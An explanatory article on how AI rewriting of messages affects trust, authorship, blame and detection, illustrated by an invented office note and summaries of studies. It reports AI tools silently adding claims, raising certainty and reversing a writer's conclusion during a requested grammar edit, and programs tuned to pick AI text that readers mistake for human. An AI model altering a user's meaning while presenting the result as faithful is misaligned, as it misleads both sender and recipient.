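# How AI rewriting of messages affects trust, authorship and blame between the people who write to each other

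## What AI rewriting is and how readers judge a sender

AI rewriting is the use of software to soften the tone, clarify the wording or correct the mistakes of a message that a person has drafted. The person then sends the new version under their own name. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do this on request, and some mail and messaging apps include a writing aid. The reader usually cannot tell that software was involved, and may judge the sender by wording the sender did not choose. Researchers have studied how this affects trust between the two people, who counts as the message's author, and who is blamed when it does harm.

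AI rewriting is one form of what researchers call AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Researchers still used that definition in 2026. It excludes conversation with an assistant such as Siri, which represents no other person, and algorithms that rank news feeds or filter email, because a field that included all of these would be too large to study. Every case it covers involves a sender, in whose name the message goes out, and a recipient, who reads it.

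### A note about a missed deadline

An invented example will serve for the rest of the subject. Ruth is compiling a quarterly report and has been waiting for sales figures from a colleague, Owen. She types:

> The figures were due Tuesday. I still don't have them. Send them today.

She reads this back, finds it harsh, and asks a chatbot to make it friendlier. It returns:

> Hi Owen, hope your week is going well! I just wanted to check in on the figures we'd planned for Tuesday. I know how busy things have been. Would you be able to send them over today? Thanks so much, Ruth

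Ruth sends the friendly version unchanged. It keeps the request and the date, drops the complaint that she is still waiting, and turns an order into a question. It also adds a claim Ruth never made, that Owen has been busy. She may not know whether he has been, or she may think he has been idle.

Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, interviewed students about their academic correspondence and found that they used AI far more for high-stakes messages to instructors, such as a request for an extension or an explanation of a missed deadline, than for messages to friends.

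### From spelling correction to full generation

Hancock and colleagues list several ways in which kinds of AI help can differ, including the medium, the software's goal and how freely it can act without supervision. The most useful for written messages is what they call magnitude, the extent of the changes the software makes. The table lists five common kinds of help, ordered roughly by magnitude.

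| Kind of help | What the sender supplies | What the software supplies | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The whole text | Repairs to single words | "Tusday" becomes "Tuesday" |
| Smart reply | One tap on a ready-made answer | A short, complete reply | Owen taps "Will do!" |
| Predictive text | The start of a word or sentence | The next few words | Ruth types "I still don't" and accepts "have them" |
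| Tone rewrite | A full draft and an instruction | A new version of the whole message | The friendly note |
| Full generation | A topic or a one-line request | The whole message | Ruth asks for "a reminder to Owen" and sends the result |

The ends of this scale are clear, but the order in the middle is debatable. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, class predictive text with spelling correction as minimal interference and put smart replies well above both, since the software writes the entire reply. The table puts predictive text above smart replies because a smart reply is a few words long and the sender picks it from a short list, while predictive text can shape every sentence of a long email. Both orders are defensible, since a single scale cannot rank tools by both the extent of AI involvement and the sender's control.

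A tone rewrite is also hard to classify because it can add content. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) divides AI involvement into four stages: help with ideas before any writing, changes to the form of a human draft, the addition of some content the human did not supply, and the expansion of a minimal prompt into a full text. Ruth asked for a change of form, but the sentence about how busy Owen has been is new content, which moves her note from the second stage to the third, perhaps without her noticing. This probably happens often when people ask for a friendlier message, because much of politeness consists of small claims about the other person's week, workload and good intentions.

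Ren and Cho identify a different threshold, the point where the writer stops writing text for the software to review and starts reviewing text the software wrote. The students they interviewed described five roles for the software, from corrector through polisher, composer and advisor to deliberator, and the change happens somewhere along that range. Ruth writes a message and then approves one the software wrote, all within a minute.

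Few experiments have tested this point of the scale. Hohenstein and Jung tested smart replies, as did *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2021). *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) compared emails that participants believed to be wholly human or wholly AI-generated. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) used a label stating that parts of a message were written with AI help, which could describe almost anything in the table. Joos and colleagues did test rewriting, which they call common but understudied, but they used posts addressed to a whole professional network, not a note to one colleague. Most conclusions about a message like Ruth's therefore come from similar cases and may not apply to hers. For example, a reader who would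 resent a fully generated apology might not mind one that AI had only corrected.

### What Owen can and cannot see

Owen sees Ruth's name, the time, and five friendly sentences. He also remembers how Ruth usually writes, if they have corresponded before. He does not see her draft or her instruction to the chatbot, and he does not know that the whole process took half a minute. He cannot tell whether Ruth considered the line about his workload or skimmed past it.

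Hohenstein and Jung write that the sender typically knows that software changed or produced the words, and the receiver does not. Hancock and colleagues suppose that recipients assume the sender wrote the message. According to Zhu and Molnar, recipients tend to remain unaware partly because senders who expect disapproval have a motive not to mention the help, and readers have no dependable way to detect it.

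Disclosure, meaning a label or a few words telling the recipient that AI helped, would close only part of this gap. "Written with AI assistance" is true whether AI corrected a comma or wrote the whole message for Ruth. The label also wouldn't show Owen the three blunt sentences she started from, which are arguably what he would most like to see.

### Trust, warmth and competence

Owen will still form some view of Ruth. Joos and colleagues use a 1995 definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues, in which trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to their actions. That willingness rests on beliefs about the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity.

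Researchers can measure trust in two ways. Stated trust is what people report on a rating scale, and behavioural trust is what they show by putting something of value at risk. Owen might rate Ruth's trustworthiness six out of seven and still not tell her the real reason the figures are late, which is that he overwrote the file. Telling her would be behavioural trust, since she could use it against him. The definition of trust is about vulnerability, so behaviour is the closer measure, but ratings are much easier to collect. Joos and colleagues acknowledge that a rating is not behaviour, and Khadpe and colleagues say they could not test for behavioural consequences with their hypothetical scenarios.

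Social psychologists use two broader terms, warmth and competence, to describe how people judge each other. Warmth is whether someone seems to mean well or ill, and it covers kindness, friendliness and trustworthiness. Competence is whether they seem able to act on their intentions. Khadpe and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Susan Fiske's work, report that people judge warmth first and give it more weight. The usual explanation is evolutionary: a stranger's intentions matter more to survival than the stranger's skill. Khadpe and colleagues also caution that the scheme comes from Western psychology and may not capture how other communities judge character.

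Mayer's account treats ability as one of the grounds of trust, whereas the warmth and competence scheme places trustworthiness under warmth and ability under competence. Two studies that both report a fall in "trust" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

Ruth's blunt draft would probably have made her look competent and rather cold. The friendly version reads as warmer, but Owen could find it pleasant without seeing Ruth herself as any warmer. Khadpe and colleagues stress that readers can judge a message one way and its sender another. For example, a hasty text full of typos may annoy its reader without making the friend who sent it seem less caring.

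### Why effort makes a message believable

A reader can reliably judge a sender from a message only if the message is good evidence about the person. Signalling theory explains when an observable act, called a signal, is good evidence of a hidden quality. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory in the 1970s for employers who cannot directly see how able an applicant is. His central point was that a signal is informative when it is easier to send for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

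Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows. Say that a reputation for consideration is worth *b* to anyone at the office. Composing a tactful reminder costs a considerate person *c*₁ in time and patience, and costs an inconsiderate person, who has to strain for every phrase, a larger amount *c*₂. If

*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂

then only considerate people find tact worth the trouble, and Owen can safely infer consideration from a tactful note. A rewriting tool pushes both costs down close to zero. Now *b* exceeds both, everybody sends tactful notes, and tact no longer separates one kind of colleague from the other.

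Zhu and Molnar write that a signal seems costly when it is hard to fake, others can verify it, or it demands some sacrifice. A handwritten apology meets all three criteria better than a text message does. They argue that generative AI weakens written messages on all three, because anyone can produce fluent sympathy, nobody can check where it came from, and writing it takes hardly any time.

The argument is strong, but its conclusion is easy to overstate. It applies only if the recipient realises that the message took less effort to write. If Owen does not think of AI, he will still give Ruth credit for the effort her note seems to show. Using AI also takes some effort. The students whom Ren and Cho interviewed checked whether AI-written messages looked machine-made and whether they sounded like the student, and Ren and Cho leave open whether delegation saves any effort once this checking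 is counted. Ruth also decided that her draft was too harsh, when plenty of people would have sent it. That decision is a small piece of evidence about her, though Owen cannot see it.

### Character or circumstances

Once Owen has an impression, he will want to explain it. Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, describes how people explain their own and others' behaviour, mainly as a result of either the person's character or the situation. Hohenstein and Jung give the example of an email that gets no answer. Someone who trusts the other party blames something like a technical fault, while someone who doesn't blames the other party's uncooperative nature. Prior trust affects the explanation, which then raises or lowers trust. Readers of short written messages are especially likely to get the explanation wrong because they have so little to go on.

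If Ruth had sent her blunt draft, Owen could have concluded that she is unpleasant, or that her manager was standing over her. How he explains the friendly version largely depends on her history with him. Hohenstein and Jung cite the finding that people credit expected behaviour to character and surprising behaviour to outside causes. If Ruth has been brusque for years, the exclamation mark and the good wishes will surprise him, and a chatbot is now an obvious outside cause. If the same words came from a colleague who is usually gracious, he would assume she wrote them herself.

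If Owen does attribute the message to the chatbot, he then has to explain why Ruth used it. He could put it down to her character, such as laziness, or to her circumstances, such as a shortage of time or the delicacy of the subject. Explaining it by her circumstances would be much kinder.

### Who wrote the words and who answers for them

"Attribution" has two further uses in work on AI and messages that are easy to confuse. Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text. Responsibility attribution means deciding who is answerable for a text or its consequences, and in what share.

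In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) had already distinguished these roles for speech. The animator is the "talking machine" from which the sound comes, the author formulated the statements, and the principal believes what the words convey and takes the position they imply. In a lecture one person is usually all three, but a politician reading a speechwriter's text is animator and principal without being author. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply the scheme to AI-written academic work and conclude that software can share in the wording while a human must remain the principal. Their conclusion is about who ought to answer for a text, not how recipients actually assign responsibility, which is an empirical question.

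The chatbot's rewrite makes the authorship of Ruth's friendly note less clear, but she is still responsible for it. Most of the phrasing is the chatbot's, and this kind of rewrite can remove the habits of style that make a writer recognisable. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) found that software trained to identify authors did much worse after a rewrite for clarity and professionalism, but lost far less accuracy after grammar correction alone. Yet Ruth read the note, approved it and sent it. The figures are still due, and if Owen wants to dispute the date, he will take it up with her. Draxler and colleagues, as summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), found that people feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

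A much smaller edit can do the reverse. Suppose Ruth had added "I cant cover for you again", and a grammar tool had dealt with the missing apostrophe by changing the sentence to "I can cover for you again". The rhythm and vocabulary would still be hers, and anyone who knows her writing would say she wrote it, but she never made that offer. If Owen relied on it, he would have good reason to hold her to it, and she would have good reason to blame the tool. Older evidence suggests that Owen would hold Ruth responsible. Hancock and colleagues note that readers continued to hold senders responsible for spelling errors and did not blame the spellchecker.

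Readers can also shift responsibility to AI when it hasn't changed a word. If Ruth had sent her three blunt sentences exactly as she typed them, but her mail program had added a notice that AI assisted with the message, Owen might well have blamed the software for the coldness.

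## What a rewrite changes in a message

Both versions of Ruth's note are about the same late sales figures, but the friendly one doesn't show how annoyed she was, and a colleague who knows her writing might not recognise it as hers. The rewrite also changes "were due Tuesday" to "we'd planned for Tuesday", which makes the deadline sound like a shared plan instead of Owen's obligation.

Tone, personal style and meaning can each change without the others, and researchers have mostly measured them separately. Most of these measurements also rely on software rather than human readers. They show how much information software can still detect after a rewrite, and a person may notice more or less.

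### Tone

The study closest to Ruth's request is Chen and Chen's *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026). They gathered almost 34,000 short English texts, including tweets, online comments and requests, most of which people had already rated for qualities such as rudeness, hostility or distress. Four freely downloadable language models then rewrote the texts, with the main instruction being "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Chen and Chen trained classifiers to estimate the human ratings from the original wording, and compared how well the classifiers ranked the texts before and after polishing.

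Llama-3.1-8B made the most changes under this instruction, altering 36% of the words. The classifiers still identified topic and overall sentiment about as well as before, but their rankings kept only 67% of their original agreement with the human ratings for politeness and 42% for hostility. Rewording alone did not cause these losses. When Chen and Chen translated the texts into German and back, which changed 21% of the words, the rankings kept at least 89% on every quality. The polishing model had removed signs of annoyance, deleting exclamation marks from 71% of the messages that contained them and swearing from 82%.

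Polishing changed the rudest messages most. The rudest fifth of the requests read as 0.70 standard deviations more polite afterward, compared with 0.22 for the politest fifth, so the two groups ended up closer together. Ruth would therefore send Owen much the same note whether she was mildly impatient or furious. The tool worked for Ruth, who wanted to hide her irritation, but Owen cannot tell a casual reminder from the last one before she goes to his manager. He also could not easily learn to detect her mood in polished messages. When Chen and Chen retrained their classifiers on polished text, the classifiers recovered 54% of the lost information about politeness and 39% of that about hostility.

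The size of the effect depends on the model and the request. Given the same instruction, Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the words and preserved 97% of the politeness signal. Asking Llama to make messages more professional cut the signal to 42%. Chen and Chen did not test "make it friendlier", but rewriting with that instruction probably hides at least as much, because its purpose is to change the tone.

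AI rewrites also tend to make workplace emails warmer. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails to settle awkward situations at a fictional company. The players' own emails ranged from curt to gracious. Language models shifted them toward a formal and empathetic tone, and the emails that had been furthest from that tone changed most. One player told two quarrelling colleagues that they would both be fired if they didn't work together. The rewrite opened with the project's due date and a word of appreciation.

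AI's tendency toward warm, formal writing seems hard to reverse. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a model to make AI-written emails cold and casual, it failed until they showed it examples written by people. The rewritten emails succeeded more often in the game than the players' originals, but GPT-4o decided which emails succeeded, and an AI judge may favour AI writing.

### Personal style

Ruth's habits of phrasing are a separate matter from her mood. Malik and Awan measure how much of a writer's style a rewrite removes with what they call the Idiolect Erasure Rate, or IER. An idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language. The formula is a subtraction:

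IER = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

Accuracy here is the share of messages that a program assigns to the right author, so the IER is in percentage points. A writing tool's IER varies with the instruction, the kind of text and the program that identifies the author.

Malik and Awan used two such programs. One, the surface model, counts short sequences of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network built to recognise authorship. It averages an author's known texts into a profile and assigns each new message to the nearest profile. To check that LUAR responds to style, they shuffled the words, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the sentences. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of a general-purpose model that relies mostly on subject matter fell only from 38.5% to 36%.

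The texts came from three collections that predate generative AI: personal blogs, internal emails from the energy company Enron, and news articles by Reuters journalists. A language model rewrote messages that the identifying programs had not seen, under three instructions. The light instruction asked only for corrections to grammar and spelling, the heavy one asked for clarity and professionalism, and the third asked for better writing that preserved the author's voice. LUAR's results under the heavy instruction were as follows.

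| Collection | Authors | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites | IER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 |
| Enron email | 20 | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 |
| Reuters news | 25 | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 |

LUAR correctly identified who wrote 163 of the 200 blog messages before rewriting and 30 after. On the 80 Enron emails, it went from 57 to 15. Guessing would give 4 in each test. The surface model's accuracy fell less, by 38.5 percentage points on blogs and 28.7 on email, probably because some of the word patterns it counts reflect subject matter, which a rewrite keeps.

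Light correction lowered the surface model's score on blogs by only 5 points. Asking the AI to preserve the author's voice helped the surface model, but rewriting still removed most of what LUAR relies on. Ruth would therefore gain little by adding "but keep it sounding like me" to her request.

News seems to be an exception because of how newspapers divide up work. Each journalist in the Reuters collection covers a particular beat, so the industry an article is about still points to its author after rewriting. When Malik and Awan identified authors only by function words, such as "of" and "but", which reveal little about the subject, accuracy on the news articles fell substantially after rewriting. The IER of 1 point therefore does not mean that the journalists' style survived. Owen may also be able to recognize Ruth's messages by topic alone, even with her name removed, if she is the only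 person who asks him for sales figures.

Reading more of Ruth's rewritten messages may do little to reveal her style. Malik and Awan tested this on 20 bloggers by pooling several messages from each. With eight original messages, LUAR identified every author. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off near 50% as they added more. Pooling averages out accidents, such as one unusually hurried post, but a rewriting tool makes similar changes every time, so they don't average out. Habits that it deletes from every message can't reappear when the messages are pooled. Still, 50% is ten times the rate of guessing among 20 people, so some trace of the writer remains.

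The study has three main limits. The model that did most of the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is very small by current standards, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini produced similar losses, between 52.5 and 60.5 points on blogs and email. Every message also came from someone the program already had a profile for, which makes identification easier than in ordinary life. Most importantly, Malik and Awan tested computer programs, not people who know the writer. Ruth's name is on the note, so Owen only has to judge whether it sounds like her. He might do that from a private joke or her usual sign-off, which LUAR was not built to look for.

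### Putting the style back

Ruth could have edited the chatbot's version before sending it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested how much of a writer's own style such editing restores, though their participants started from a full AI draft, not from a rewrite of their own text as Ruth did. The 81 people in the analysis chose kinds of writing where their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Each wrote two pieces alone. For four more pieces, they supplied the details, a language model wrote the draft, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

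Baumler and colleagues used LUAR to measure how participants' edits changed the style of AI drafts. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' own unaided writing, and this shift was toward each person's style rather than human writing in general. Participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", switched to British spelling, cut flowery phrases and added religious language to condolence letters. But the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to the same person's unaided writing.

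The participants did not notice this gap and rated their edited texts as just as true to their own style as the ones they had written alone. They may have overlooked signs of AI writing that LUAR detected, or LUAR may respond to features that people don't regard as part of their style. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the editors, because each person's unaided samples came from different tasks, and someone may write an apology and a wedding speech in different styles. Nobody showed the texts to their supposed recipients, so the study doesn't establish whether a spouse or friend would have noticed.

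Editing a text may make it feel like one's own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay, 55 of them with a chatbot available. Those who let it write much of the text said the essay was less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with it as people who worked alone. Ruth, who changed nothing, is closer to these writers than to the people who reworked their drafts.

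### A common style

Baumler and colleagues also found that an edited text resembled other participants' edited texts more than it resembled its author's unaided writing. Participants made individual additions but left the same features of the text in place.

Similar convergence appears when AI revises text that people wrote themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three commercial models the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments on them, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that took them all in much the same direction.

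The models' essays were also more formal and read less like someone speaking from experience. Students who revised their own work typically changed how often they used any type of word by less than 5%. Models told to make only minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used at least 40% more adjectives.

A common style can also be one culture's style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally familiar topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles in both what they wrote about and how they wrote it, and the Americans gained more in efficiency. Writers can refuse suggestions like these one at a time as they write, but a tool that replaces the whole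 message gives them fewer chances to refuse. If such a tool also favors Western styles, a writer who learned courtesy in another culture would lose more from a "polite" rewrite than Ruth does.

### Changes of meaning

A rewrite may make Ruth's message less individual, and if it changes the meaning, it can also lose her figures. In *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) compared rewrites of four Dutch business letters by three experienced editors and by the ChatGPT of late 2023 and early 2024. One letter told an employer how to claim benefits for an employee about to go on maternity leave. Asked simply to make the text reader-friendly, ChatGPT opened with "Congratulations on the upcoming expansion of your team!", mistakenly treating the baby as a new member of staff. The original had explained that if the employee was ill shortly before her leave, she would receive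 sickness benefit and the sick days would be deducted from the leave. The rewrite said only that such a period could affect the length of the leave, so an employer relying on it would not have learned the rule.

ChatGPT did better when Janssen and colleagues asked more exactly for language at level B1, the intermediate level on the European scale of language ability. Its letters then contained no errors and were about as readable as the editors'. A detailed eight-step instruction, modelled on how the editors worked, did worse and led to mistakes about who pays benefits to whom. With four letters, one attempt at each and a model about three years old, the experiment is weak evidence of how often current tools fail. It does show two ways they can fail, by adding a pleasantry that doesn't fit and by replacing a definite rule with a vague one. The chatbot made very similar changes to Ruth's note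 when it assumed that Owen had been busy and turned a deadline into a plan.

An AI model can change a claim even when asked to correct grammar. In a text from the collection that Abdulhai and colleagues used, a student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked for a grammar edit, a Claude model dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reasoning by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

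In Chen and Chen's test, by contrast, an instruction to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation changed 3% to 6% of the words and kept nearly all the information about tone. The instructions may explain the difference. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave their models the expert's comments, which dealt with content, while Chen and Chen told theirs to change nothing else. A sender who wants only corrections should probably say so explicitly.

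The lost "perhaps" fits a wider tendency of AI paraphrases to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used another model to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific sentences changed the level of certainty, and most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the radiology sentences. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall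 tendency to raise certainty.

Hedges also matter in personal messages, which Belem and colleagues did not test. Suppose Owen drafts a reply to Ruth saying "I should probably have them by Thursday", and his rewriting tool turns it into "I'll have them to you by Thursday". Ruth now has a promise that Owen never meant to make, and she may pass the date on to her manager.

Senders can catch such changes by reading carefully, but tests of AI checkers suggest that this probably gets harder the more a tool rewrites. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages of explanatory prose, for example from "often" to "always" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Four language models then judged whether each altered passage kept the original's meaning. When the rest of the passage was identical, one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved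 12 of 73. When another model had also reworded the rest, it wrongly approved 60 of 77. In one case it identified the change from "often" to "always" but labelled it minor and approved the passage.

A short checklist told the judges to look for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and similar features. With it, DeepSeek's wrong approvals fell to 1 of 78, but Gemma, the weakest of the four judges, still wrongly approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist would also lead the judges to reject good paraphrases, but one judge did become stricter, rejecting about a tenth of the passages whose only change was a heading.

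Asking a chatbot whether the new version "still says the same thing" is therefore a weak safeguard for Ruth. She would do better to compare her three sentences with the five in the friendly note and check what each version commits her and Owen to. She would then see that the note leaves out that the figures are late.

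## Whether recipients can recognise AI-rewritten text

Owen will discover that Ruth used a chatbot only if he wonders whether she did and then judges correctly. Most experiments test only the judgement, because researchers tell participants that AI may have written some of the texts and ask which ones. Someone who scores well on such a test may still never suspect AI when reading ordinary emails.

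Some readers suspect AI writing without being prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers of books about AI and machine learning raise that question. It leaves open whether these reviewers recognised AI writing or wrongly accused human authors. People who buy such books are also already thinking about AI, while Owen may not be when reading a note about sales figures.

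### Shared but mistaken cues

The best-known evidence that people cannot recognise AI-written text comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022). In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions of the kind people post on professional, dating and home-rental sites. Some came from real profiles, and language models from before the release of ChatGPT had written the others in full. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy was 51.6% when participants were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

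Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they were not guessing at random. Since they were right only half the time, they must have shared habits of judgement that didn't work. To find these habits, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain an answer and tested which features of a profile predicted their answers. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and talk of family as signs of a human writer, but AI profiles used the first person and mentioned family about as often as human ones. Participants also suspected AI when they saw grammatical mistakes or long words, both of which were more typical of the human profiles.

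Repetition and nonsense in the profiles gave some evidence of their source. A separate group of 1,300 people marked the profiles with these faults, and a rule based only on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time. Participants in the main experiments noticed the same faults, but they also relied on mistaken cues, which cancelled out the benefit.

Software can exploit such predictable mistakes. In the other three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, and used these programs to select AI-written profiles. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

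Asking a chatbot for a friendlier message may have a similar effect by accident, because participants also associated warm language with human writers. The chatbot's version of Ruth's note contains good wishes, a contraction and two sentences that begin with "I". Judged by these cues, it looks at least as human as the three cold sentences she typed herself.

### Readers who write with AI

People have since had several years to get used to AI writing, and some have become good at spotting it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles.

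Four of the freelancers did not use chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labelled 51.7% of the human ones as AI, so they did little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five often used chatbots for writing and editing. They had no training or feedback, but they identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 4% of the human ones.

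Russell and colleagues then gave these five frequent users four more sets of articles. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and from o1-pro with and without instructions to sound human. Across all 300 articles, the five's majority vote was wrong once. In their written explanations, they cited words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", along with formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The other four participants had suspected any unusual word or neutral tone.

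This result shows that accurate readers exist, but not how common they are. Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge in a first group of five and then recruited four more with a similar background. The majority vote also hides differences between the five. One of them identified only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, and another mistook 30% of the human articles in one set for AI text. These differences matter for Owen because he reads his email alone and has no majority vote to rely on.

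This probably applies only partly to a message like Ruth's. An article of several hundred words gives readers many chances to notice an overused word, as well as a structure and a conclusion to judge. The friendly note has 41 words and none of the vocabulary that the frequent users listed. Ruth also supplied its subject, so Owen can't recognise it by a lack of specific content. He might still recognise "I just wanted to check in" as typical of a chatbot if he uses one every day, but plenty of people wrote that phrase before chatbots existed.

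The cues may also go out of date. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained a simple classifier on 14 measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It separated human texts from those of seven freely downloadable models with at least 92% accuracy, but with newer commercial models its accuracy was 82% for Gemini-3-Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini.

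### Why rewriting is the hard case

When a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, a reader can in principle find where the author changes, but an AI rewrite of a person's message has no such boundary. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls such text homogeneous, meaning that every sentence mixes the human's ideas with the software's wording. In "Would you be able to send them over today?", the request and the deadline are Ruth's and the courtesy is the chatbot's, so it would be wrong to attribute the sentence to either one alone.

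AI editing also leaves a different trace from AI generation. Shan and colleagues found that fully generated texts had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones and spread their words more evenly. When three models edited 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, the vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and the words were spread less evenly. Editing most clearly reduced the share of words that carry content, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". But that reduction is clearest when each edited text is compared with its original, which a recipient never sees.

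Shan and colleagues' classifier ranked a random AI-generated text above a random human one 97% of the time, but a random AI-edited text above a human one only 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Readers who have learned to recognise what chatbots write from scratch may therefore have learned the wrong signs for rewrites.

The closest test with human readers is the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small model Gemma 3 rewrite six real posts from before 2020 under instructions such as "Refine this post." Each of 214 LinkedIn users judged four posts, three rewritten and one original, without being told the proportion. They were right 49% of the time, while calling every post AI-altered would have scored 75%. They spotted 43% of the rewritten posts. If the 49% counts every judgement equally, they also recognised roughly two thirds of the originals,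 so they tended to assume a human writer and were only slightly more suspicious of the rewritten posts.

Longer instructions made the rewriting easier to spot, even when they included a request not to sound like AI, probably because a heavier rewrite leaves more to notice. AI rewriting may also be unusually hard to spot on LinkedIn, because many people there already wrote polished professional prose. The same polish might stand out more in a quick note between colleagues.

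A smaller experiment suggests that people can sense a difference that software misses, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people, most of them recruited through friends and classmates, write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detector would analyse their submission. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges, who did not know that both writers had access to the chatbot, picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time, although the two groups' texts looked alike on every feature Tabach measured.

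One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure falls to about 52%. The 1,999 comparisons also used only 41 texts, so they are far from independent, and Tabach acknowledges that the statistical test may overstate the result. The judges' preference for the unaided writer is arguably more interesting than the effect of the warning, although it concerns one person. Most of the other writers had pasted in the chatbot's text nearly unchanged, so the judges were often comparing two generated texts. They also saw two pieces side by side, whereas Owen has one note.

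### What detectors make of polished text

Owen could paste the note into an AI detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to come from AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve detectors on human writing that AI had polished. They started with 300 human texts, 50 from each of six kinds of writing, including emails. Five language models polished the texts to different degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or changed a set percentage of the words. After discarding versions that strayed too far from the original meaning, Saha and Feizi had about 14,700 samples.

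The detectors often flagged texts that AI had barely changed. After extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o, they labelled between 10% and 75% of the texts as AI-generated, depending on the detector. GLTR flagged about 7% of the untouched human texts but 41% of those with extremely minor polishing. Heavier polishing often made little difference. RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged slightly fewer texts when the model was told to change 75% of the words than when told to change 1%.

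The flag rate also depended on which model polished the text. On average, detectors flagged 46% of the samples polished by the older and smaller Llama 2 and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. If two employees asked for the same light correction, the one with the older tool could be about twice as likely to be suspected of cheating.

Saha and Feizi count flags on lightly polished text as false alarms. The flags are arguably correct, since AI did change these texts, but they still mislead because people read "AI-generated" as a claim about the whole text. The high flag rates also partly reflect the cut-off scores Saha and Feizi chose. For each detector, they used the score that best separated purely human texts from purely AI ones. For the commercial detector Pangram, that score was only 0.01, so even a faint sign of AI triggers a flag.

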